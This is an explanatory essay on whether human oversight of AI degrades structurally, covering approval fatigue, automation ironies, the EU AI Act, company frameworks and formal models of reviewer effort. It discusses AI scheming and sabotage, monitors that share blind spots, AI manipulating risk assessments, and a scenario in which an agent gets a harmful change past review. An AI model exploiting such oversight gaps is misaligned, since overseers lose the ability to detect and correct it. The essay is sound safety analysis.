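# Whether human oversight can be relied on to control advanced AI, and the case that it degrades structurally

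## What human oversight is and what a structural failure would be

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system's behaviour and can correct, override or stop it. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a brain scan and a factory worker who can press a button to stop a robot. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and AI companies rely on it in their own safety policies. Both depend on people noticing when the system goes wrong and acting in time.

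Doubts about that assumption are older than modern AI. Some are about individual reviewers, who may be careless, tired or badly trained. The structural case against human oversight is about the conditions of the work. Errors are rare, and the system produces more than anyone can read and works faster than a person can think. Reviewers gain little from checking, their skills fade without practice, and the system may be better at the task than they are. If these conditions cause the failures, a more careful reviewer in the same job will fail as well.

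### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. Suppose a software developer uses Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to repair a faulty program. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent by default requests approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. This arrangement is called a "human in the loop" because each action waits until a person approves or refuses it. A long repair can bring dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless, but one may be for a command that deletes a folder the developer needs. Anthropic's engineers write that after enough clicks on "approve", people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The engineers call this approval fatigue.

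The developer can also switch off approval requests, watch the work and interrupt when something looks wrong. This is called intervention by exception, or having a human "on the loop", and experienced users move towards it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage records, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops. Anthropic takes this rise as a sign that experienced users still monitor actively. That may be right, but the records don't include the errors that users let pass, so we can't tell from them which way of working is safer.

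Someone who intervenes only in exceptions must also decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods had controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through incidents in an imagined air traffic system where aircraft would choose more of their own paths and the controller would manage only the exceptions. They concluded that this role puts controllers in a double bind. The developer faces a similar problem, because stopping the agent at the first odd command loses much of the time it was supposed to save, but by waiting, the developer may let it delete the folder.

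### Control before the fact, oversight after it

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, two activities that laws and standards tend to conflate. They define control as action taken before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight mostly happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and works by detecting failures, repairing the damage and giving people reasons to avoid further failures. By these definitions, the developer who approves each command exercises control, while one who reads the log the next morning, finds the deletion and restores the folder from a backup exercises oversight. Live monitoring falls between the two. They class it as active oversight, and it prevents harm only by triggering a control, such as a halt.

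Whether a person is an outside overseer or a human in the loop depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood themselves point out that an inspector at the end of an automated production line could be either. Most writers use "oversight" for both activities. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they measure its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Their definition covers both a radiologist who corrects one report and a designer who studies months of results and retrains the model.

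The narrower terms, control and oversight, are still useful because the two activities fail differently. Control fails when a person cannot keep up with the system. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time, and Manheim and Homewood think the same is true of AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the software's developers often do not understand. Oversight after the fact fails when nobody can undo the action. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but a company cannot unsend an email to a customer. Both control and oversight depend on detecting the failure. Manheim and Homewood distinguish errors that reviewers miss through an ordinary slip, which a further review may find, from types of error that reviewers lack the understanding to recognise, which more review will not catch.

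### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, understanding, time, authority and motivation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives these needs from four conditions.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The developer must see the whole command, know what it would do and know what to do instead.
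- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, as opposed to wanting the queue of requests to be empty.

Lack of time undermines these conditions, though having enough time is not a separate one. With only a few seconds per request, the developer cannot learn enough to judge, and with even less time cannot press the button. Motivation supports both self-control and fitting intentions, but some well-meant rules weaken it. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand.

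The list deliberately omits competence, which consists largely of knowing what to do and being able to do it, and so works through the other conditions. A competent person can therefore still be an ineffective overseer. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. The job itself causes that overseer to lack self-control in the relevant sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring about a catastrophe, applies the same reasoning to approvals, which it says become largely a formality without usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome.

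### Counting the errors that get through

The error rate, p, is the share of the system's actions that are wrong or harmful before any review. The catch rate, q, is the probability that the reviewer detects and stops a given error. An error gets through only if the system makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the residual error rate is p(1 − q). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses this formula but makes q depend on how much effort the reviewer chooses to make.

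Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and people review all of them.

| Error rate (p) | Errors made per day | Catch rate (q) | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 70% | 35 | 15 |

The company starts with the figures in the top row and then buys a system that makes a tenth as many errors. If its reviewers stay as sharp as before, one error a day gets through. If their catch rate falls to 15%, 8.5 get through, which is still fewer than the original 10. So a falling catch rate doesn't necessarily mean rising harm. But it loses five sixths of the reduction in errors that the safer system could have brought, and it makes review poor value, because the company now pays for about 6,700 reviews per error caught, up from 111.

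Harm does rise when the catch rate falls too far for the lower error rate to make up for it. In the bottom row, the new system makes half as many errors as the old one, but reviewers catch only 70% of them, so 15 get through. They would have to catch 80% to let through no more errors than before. Harm can also rise with volume. If confidence in the system with the 0.1% error rate leads the company to run 100,000 actions a day, the system will make about 100 errors a day, and reviewers who catch 15% of them will let 85 through.

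The formula counts every error equally, so it makes oversight look more effective than it is if reviewers catch typing mistakes but miss deletions. It also leaves out correct actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks or alters. Gaube and colleagues warn that human intervention can introduce its own errors and biases.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The share of errors that human overseers catch can fall even when nobody has become lazier. The classic explanation comes from industrial plants and flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think of human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

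Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something is wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Operators are also slower to recall how the plant behaves when they seldom use that knowledge. They need to know the current state of the process too. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly lacks that knowledge. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

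Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more fundamental problem is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

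*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no new experiment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and sum up the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". In one respect, a developer overseeing an agent is worse off than the plant operators in the earlier paper. The operators could compare readings with target values, but generated text and code often have no single correct answer to check against.

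### The substitution test

In *Human error*, Reason (2000), a psychologist who studied accidents, generalized this way of thinking. He contrasted a person approach, which traces errors to forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, with a system approach, which traces them to the conditions of work. His main evidence for the system approach was that the same circumstances provoke similar errors "regardless of the people involved".

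In 1995 Johnston, a training captain at the airline Aer Lingus, proposed a test for telling the two apart, which Reason describes in *Achieving a safe culture*. The test is whether someone from the same work area, with comparable qualifications and experience, would probably have behaved any differently from the person whose act led to the accident, given how events looked at the time. If not, blaming that person only hides the defects of the system.

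Reason discusses technicians who miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage at night. One walked beneath the aircraft with a flashlight only to save effort. Another did the same because the work stand was broken, there were no strong lights, the shift was understaffed and the aircraft was about to leave. A conscientious colleague in the first technician's place would have fetched the stand and lights and had a better chance of seeing the crack, but would probably have missed it in the second technician's place.

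A failure of oversight is structural if it persists when one competent reviewer replaces another. In the deletion example, the test is whether a different developer, given the same stream of requests and the same deadline, would also let the deletion through. Johnston's test is a thought experiment for deciding on blame, but researchers can run this version by giving many reviewers the same task. They also need a harder version, because Johnston's substitute is only comparable to the original person, and the structural case is that better trained and more careful people would fail too.

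A structural failure is not inevitable. Reason wrote that such traps catch people repeatedly but not invariably. He based his system approach on the premise that managers can change working conditions, even though they cannot change human nature. He cited nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres that did exacting work for years with very few accidents.

### How strong a claim

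Writers who call the failure of oversight "structural" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that oversight degrades under present designs. Mitchell and colleagues defend this claim, blaming the way companies build and deploy agents. As remedies, they propose deliberate pauses, interfaces that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, rotation of reviewers, and practice to preserve skills. A developer who stops reading approval requests is evidence only for this modest claim, because a different design might have kept the developer's attention.

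A stronger claim is that oversight degrades as systems improve unless spending on it rises. Bainbridge's remark about training is an early form of this claim. Yin and colleagues prove a version of it for reviewers whose pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work. The pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero, because a reviewer who accepts everything is nearly always right. If the claim is correct, reliable oversight may be possible, but people will stop paying for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a commercial pressure to stop. Even where effective oversight of agents is feasible, its cost can undermine the reason for using them, which is that they work on their own.

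The strongest claim is that no arrangement can keep oversight reliable. Yin and colleagues' own remedy counts against this claim, at least where the problem is motivation. They plant known errors in the stream of work and pay a bonus for catching them, which in their model sustains effort at a finite cost however rare natural errors become. Trials are needed to show whether real reviewers respond as the model predicts, since Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. The model also assumes that a reviewer who makes a full effort catches every error. That assumption fails when the system is so much more capable than its overseer that the overseer cannot recognise the error, and the strongest claim is most likely to be true in that case. Bainbridge faced a similar limit with failures that unfold within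 seconds, too fast for any operator. She wrote that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

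## Where laws, company frameworks and safety cases rely on oversight

Laws, company policies and safety cases give people the job of overseeing AI systems. These documents are good evidence of what their writers expect overseers to do, but weaker evidence that overseers can do it, because assigning someone to catch errors doesn't show how many they will catch. That would require further evidence, such as a test of how many errors reviewers catch.

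### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Suppose an employer buys an AI system that ranks job applicants and asks a recruiter to oversee it. The AI Act classes many uses of AI in hiring as high-risk, and Article 14 governs the oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current text, which appears online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies the system must enable the recruiter, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

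- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

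Most of these abilities concern the power to change the outcome or knowledge of the situation, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Article 14 has much less on the overseer's attention and motives. It contains no rule about how many cases a person may review in an hour, or about what the person gains or loses by overriding the system. A recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon could have all five abilities and still accept the system's ranking unchanged. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no test a supplier could use to show that oversight is effective.

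Article 14 names only one weakness of human overseers, automation bias, and its only requirement about the bias is that suppliers help overseers stay aware of it. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that this focus on suppliers does not adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause the bias. If oversight degrades structurally, making a recruiter aware of automation bias will help little while they still have 400 applications to review.

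The employer controls the recruiter's workload, but its own duties are light. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain risks arise. A supplier can meet Article 14 partly by specifying measures for the employer to carry out, but the Act does not clearly oblige the employer to carry them out. For example, a supplier might specify a second reviewer for every rejected applicant, and the employer might leave that post empty without breaking the law.

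Article 14 is even less suited to AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that it presupposes an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. An emergency shutdown works only if people can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is hard for an agent that keeps meeting new situations. Returning the agent to a safe state does not help once it has done something irreversible. Many agents also fall outside Article 14 because they are not high-risk systems under the Act. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a separate Code of Practice, which lists loss of control as a risk but offers little guidance on how to oversee an agent.

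None of the duties in Article 14 applies yet, so there is no record of how oversight under it works in practice. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that on 29 June 2026 the Council gave final approval to a regulation postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the duties were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the one that ranks applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight is effective without offering evidence, and leaves standards bodies to define a kind of oversight that would justify that assumption.

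### Green's survey of government policies

The policy scholar Ben Green had made a similar objection to older rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm. Others required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that human involvement be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

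He also argued that such policies do harm by legitimising flawed tools. If critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can answer that an official makes the final decision. The agency then adopts the tool without fixing it, and the official takes the blame for its errors. Green wanted to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all, show empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

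A survey of policies can show what governments require, but the claim that people fail to provide it depends on the experiments Green cites. Most of those experiments involve people who receive a prediction or recommendation, which is closer to the recruiter's job than to supervising an agent. The argument that human oversight policies legitimize these tools also assumes that agencies would have rejected or repaired some of them if they could not have promised oversight. If an agency would have used the tool anyway, even a weak reviewer may be better than none.

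### What the companies' frameworks ask of people

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks of their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now in version 3.4, relies on people to notice problems and approve decisions.

Noticing misbehavior matters most for what the policy calls misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which have enough access and ability to sabotage an AI company's work. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would probably combine restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the models can commit sabotage, and evidence that they are not inclined to. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The recommendation does not specify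 what share of sabotage attempts code review or monitoring should catch.

If AI becomes able to automate AI research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. This is sensible, since no staff could read all the logs, but people would then depend on AI to identify which logs need their attention.

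Unlike someone approving an agent's commands, the people who review risks under the policy don't have to decide in seconds, and several of them have reason to look for mistakes. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a report on the risks of its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust receive the report, and must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' models. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version.

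Anthropic warns in its policy that, at the most advanced level it considers, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the results. An executive with a month to read the report could then approve a false conclusion because the data in it were false. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that level, and for an outside review of reports on such models when redactions would keep the public from judging the risk.

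In some cases work stops until a person has reviewed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The company restarted most of the training with an automatic classifier checking for problems, but kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them. This kind of oversight delays training, so Anthropic can only use it for a small part of the work.

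OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on human oversight mainly at the point of approval. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards for a dangerous capability are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. When OpenAI published a document on legal compliance in May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. The advisory group must decide whether safeguards are sufficient with no published standard to judge them against.

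The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The company's assumptions about human overseers are easier to examine in a safety case its researchers published the same year.

### Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case

An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developers do not want. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned. Their argument does not require proving that the model's goals are good, which would be harder.

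The argument has two steps. First, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances. Second, tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these. The first step relies on human oversight. The researchers reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. If ordinary oversight is weaker than this, a less skilled model could do severe harm, and the tests would have used too high a threshold.

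In April 2026, outside reviewers Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues looked for the evidence behind the safety case's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). A diagram in the safety case labels that evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, which they called an "intuitive analogy".

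They offered two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth. In both, ordinary controls failed to stop a change from reaching a system with great power over others.

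How much these examples prove depends on what counts as severe harm, which the safety case does not define. Barrett and colleagues set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold, but the Knight Capital incident does not. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and even the CrowdStrike outage may be too small to fit that description.

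Both incidents were also accidents, whereas the safety case is about sabotage. In one respect, this makes them stronger evidence. If reviewers let through a destructive change that nobody had tried to hide, a saboteur might only need to make a change look ordinary. But oversight also deters employees from sabotage, because they expect an investigation afterwards, and accidents do not show how many people this has discouraged. It is far from clear that an investigation would deter an AI system in the same way. The examples refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause great damage, but they do not show how often oversight fails, since nobody has counted the dangerous changes that reviewers stopped.

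Barrett and colleagues also built a counter-case, a structured argument that the reliance on human oversight is unjustified. They begin by pointing out that the safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can halt it and how quickly, or which tools the model may use. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment to a research team or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

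The counter-case also includes objections to the comparison with employees. AI systems work faster and produce more than people can realistically review. Many copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so one flaw can appear in all of them. A model with superhuman coding ability could write something harmful without needing to hide it, because a reviewer would not understand it. The company also has economic reasons to relax its checks, and its trust in the system is likely to grow. The reviewers add the familiar weaknesses of overseers, such as automation bias and time pressure. They note that in one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

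In one of their scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent work on a system close to live services. The agent changes the application and its configuration, writes a plausible summary, and passes the automatic tests. A colleague approves the change without seeing that it makes an outage much more likely. When traffic later varies as it normally does, the service fails and takes down payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs coding skill but not stealth or situational awareness, so this could happen even if the safety case is right that the model lacks those two abilities.

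Google DeepMind had already listed several of these objections in the safety case. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems may act too fast for human overseers, that large volumes of AI-written code may weaken review, and that economic incentives may lead a developer to oversee AI less closely than it oversees staff. They still expected the argument to hold in the near future. The company clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers complained that the company neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

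The review has limits. Six people worked on it for about one day a week over three months, mostly from published documents, and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They also had no measurements of how well the company's reviewers perform. They showed that the case for relying on oversight was missing a premise, but did not show that oversight at Google DeepMind fails.

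### Oversight as one layer among several

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that no company relies on human oversight alone. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of defence against people who misuse its models: access controls, classifiers that filter conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough monitoring, and detection of successful attacks afterwards (Anthropic, 2026). Each layer was meant to catch what earlier ones had missed, and human reviewers would handle the edge cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similarly layered argument about misalignment, starting with claims that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that the expected harm is low, before turning to mitigations such as monitoring and the review of code changes. With several layers, a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors is still useful.

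The reply is sound as far as it goes, but how much each extra check helps depends on whether the checks tend to miss the same actions. Suppose an automatic monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a human reviewer also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, both miss the same action only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and a third independent check of the same quality would cut that to 0.1%. In general, the share that gets past two checks is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate *among the actions the first missed*. If the reviewer misses half of the actions that got past the monitor, 5% of harmful actions get through. If the reviewer misses all of them, 10% get through, the same as with no reviewer.

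Two checks can share a structural weakness and still fail on different cases. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, except in police, border and asylum work where the law considers this disproportionate. If the job is so dull that both people's attention wanders, each will miss many false matches, but seldom the same ones, so the second person is still a real safeguard. If the photograph is blurred and the wrong person closely resembles the right one, both may accept the match for the same reason.

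A safeguard also has to be running to count towards a safety case. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Any safety calculation that assumed the classifiers covered that traffic would have been wrong, however well they worked elsewhere.

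There are particular reasons to expect the failures of different oversight layers to overlap with AI systems. A misleading summary of a code change can deceive both the human reviewer and an automatic monitor that reads it. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may share the model's blind spots. If AI helps write the monitors, tests and logging software, an error or sabotage there can weaken several layers at once. Barrett and colleagues found no evidence in Google DeepMind's safety case that its layers of oversight were independent. They suggested that the company provide such evidence, along with records of how reviewers and monitors perform under realistic attack. Researchers can measure the overlap by giving people and automatic monitors the same actions to check, as some have begun to do with coding agents.

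## Formal models of a reviewer's effort and capacity

Reviewers may catch fewer errors as an AI system improves because checking is no longer worth the effort. Economists study such problems with principal–agent models, in which an employer pays a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School applied one to AI in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). They found that when pay depends on accuracy, keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. A model like this can show which conditions would lead a sensible person to stop checking, and so what an employer would have to change, although it can't show how real reviewers behave.

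### Why rare errors make checking expensive

Suppose a reviewer checks an AI system's outputs and earns a reward R for each one that ends up correct. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the catch rate equal the effort, so that a reviewer at e = 0.5 catches half of the errors. Let the effort cost the reviewer e²/2, so that each extra bit of care costs more than the last. An error gets through with probability p(1 − e), and the reviewer's expected gain per output is

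R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

A small increase in effort raises the expected reward at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate e. The reviewer does best at e = Rp, where the two rates are equal. The error rate p appears because effort changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake. If p is 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs can expect to improve one of them, and would have earned the reward for the other 999 without looking.

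| Error rate (p) | Reward needed for e = 0.5 | Effort if the reward stays at 5 | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs, at a reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.005 | 1 |

Holding effort at 0.5 costs the employer a hundred times as much at an error rate of 0.1% as at 10%. If the reward stays at 5, effort nearly disappears as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, but fewer errors get through because the system makes so few. Between the top two rows, however, a more accurate system lets more errors through. When the system errs 20% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and no errors get through, but when it errs 10% of the time, 50 per 1,000 do.

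An employer in that position might sensibly prefer the worse system. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists this among the possible responses to the paradox, along with delaying adoption of the better system, or relying on it alone and accepting occasional failures. The summary recommends AI that is predictably weak at particular tasks, so that reviewers know where to look. In the example, ten errors among 10,000 outputs are an error rate of 0.1%. If all ten fall among 100 outputs that the reviewer can recognise as risky, the error rate among those is 10%, and a reward of 5 is again enough to sustain half effort on them.

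### Two theorems about pay for accuracy

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on these particular formulas. The cost of effort can follow any rising curve that never gets flatter, and the catch rate can follow any rising curve that never gets steeper and reaches 100% at full effort. The reviewer knows the error rate and the payment rule, and chooses the effort that maximises expected pay, as the reviewer values it, minus the cost of effort. Payments cannot be negative, so the employer cannot fine the reviewer.

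Their Theorem 3.1 covers a risk-neutral reviewer whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs. To keep effort above any chosen minimum, expected pay per task must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that minimum. Random spot checks don't lower this amount, because an employer that inspects one output in ten must pay ten times as much for each correct output it inspects.

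Theorem 3.2 covers every rule under which pay depends only on accuracy and never falls as accuracy rises, including bonuses for reaching a target. For a risk-neutral reviewer, expected pay must be at least C log(1/p), which also grows without limit as p approaches zero. Extra effort raises accuracy only by an amount proportional to p, so to make that effort worthwhile, pay must rise more and more steeply, and without limit, as accuracy approaches 100%. But the logarithm grows slowly: when p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and log(1/p) only triples. The general theorem therefore guarantees a much smaller rise in cost than the theorem about straight-line pay.

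The proof of Theorem 3.2 also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can change the rule as the system improves and, in theory, avoid the rising cost. At p = 0.1%, the employer in the example could offer a prize of about 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs that contains no errors. A reviewer at e = 0.5 would win it about 61% of the time, and no other level of effort would leave the reviewer better off. Expected pay would be about 0.5 per output, compared with 500 under the simple reward. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, the employer could get the same result with batches of 10,000.

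Such a prize is difficult to use because someone has to find every error in the batch of 1,000 outputs, which is the job the employer was trying to pay for. It makes sense mainly where mistakes are soon discovered without a check, as when a payment to the wrong account brings a complaint.

### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy, planting errors, can be added to the same example. The employer puts an error into a share ρ of the tasks and pays a bonus b for each planted error the reviewer corrects. With the same cost of effort as before, the reviewer's expected gain is ρbe − e²/2, which is highest at e = ρb. This level of effort doesn't depend on how often the AI makes errors of its own. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, effort returns to 0.5, for an expected bonus of 0.25 per task.

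Planted errors work only if reviewers can't tell them from ordinary work without checking. If a reviewer thinks an output has only a 1% chance of containing a planted error, a bonus of 10 produces an effort of 0.1. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural, or altering its outputs, which is easier to do in bulk but produces errors that are easier to spot. They add that in work such as proofreading, finding the mistake takes most of the effort, so a planted error can be somewhat easy to correct and still make people read carefully. With either method, the employer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

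Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on existing survey and protein data, with simulated reviewers who behaved as the model assumes. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. Those savings depend on real reviewers responding to bonuses in the same way.

### Fines, visible effort and conscience

The paradox depends partly on the rule against fines. Suppose the employer pays a fixed wage and charges the reviewer 500 for each error that gets through, at an error rate of 0.1%. The reviewer again chooses e = 0.5. The expected fine is 0.25 per output and the effort costs 0.125, so a wage of 0.375 covers both. After collecting the fines, the employer pays only 0.125 per output on average. But one missed error would cost the reviewer the wages from more than 1,300 outputs, which few reviewers would accept or could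 afford. The threat of losing a job or a licence can work like a fine, so the paradox may be weaker for a surgeon than for someone paid by the item. Legal liability might have a similar effect. In the theoretical study *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh found that making the operators of an AI system liable for its harms can be desirable only if liability leads them to monitor the system.

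When employers cannot fine workers, vigilance can become more expensive even if AI errors stay as common as before. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes all work easier, and merely adequate work most of all. Careful work always succeeds, while minimal effort succeeds some of the time. To get careful work, the employer must pay a wage for success that is at least the extra cost of care divided by the chance that minimal effort fails. Suppose that chance is 20%, careful work costs the worker 3 and minimal effort costs 2. The wage must be at least 5. If AI lowers the two costs to 2.5 and 1, the job gets easier, but the wage must rise to at least 7.5. Fahn and colleagues show that firms may respond by redesigning the job around low effort and low pay, even when careful work would create more value overall.

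All these models assume that the employer cannot see effort. An employer who can see it can pay for checking directly. Review software makes some effort visible by recording which files a reviewer opened and for how long. But a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, just as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down readings without taking them in.

The models also largely leave out professional pride. Fahn and colleagues treat intrinsic motivation as one possible source of the minimum effort a worker supplies anyway. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms "alone are not enough" when AI rarely fails. The example suggests that whether they are enough depends on what the reviewer cares about. A reviewer who wants to prevent harm, and values each correct output at v on top of the pay, chooses e = (R + v)p. Both the concern about harm and the pay then motivate less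 effort as errors become rarer. A reviewer who thinks it wrong to approve anything unread gets satisfaction from checking itself. If that satisfaction is worth k per unit of effort, the reviewer chooses e = Rp + k, and k remains however rare errors become. An employer would therefore do better to hire or train for the second attitude, if it lasts through months of finding no errors.

### Deciding whether to delegate at all

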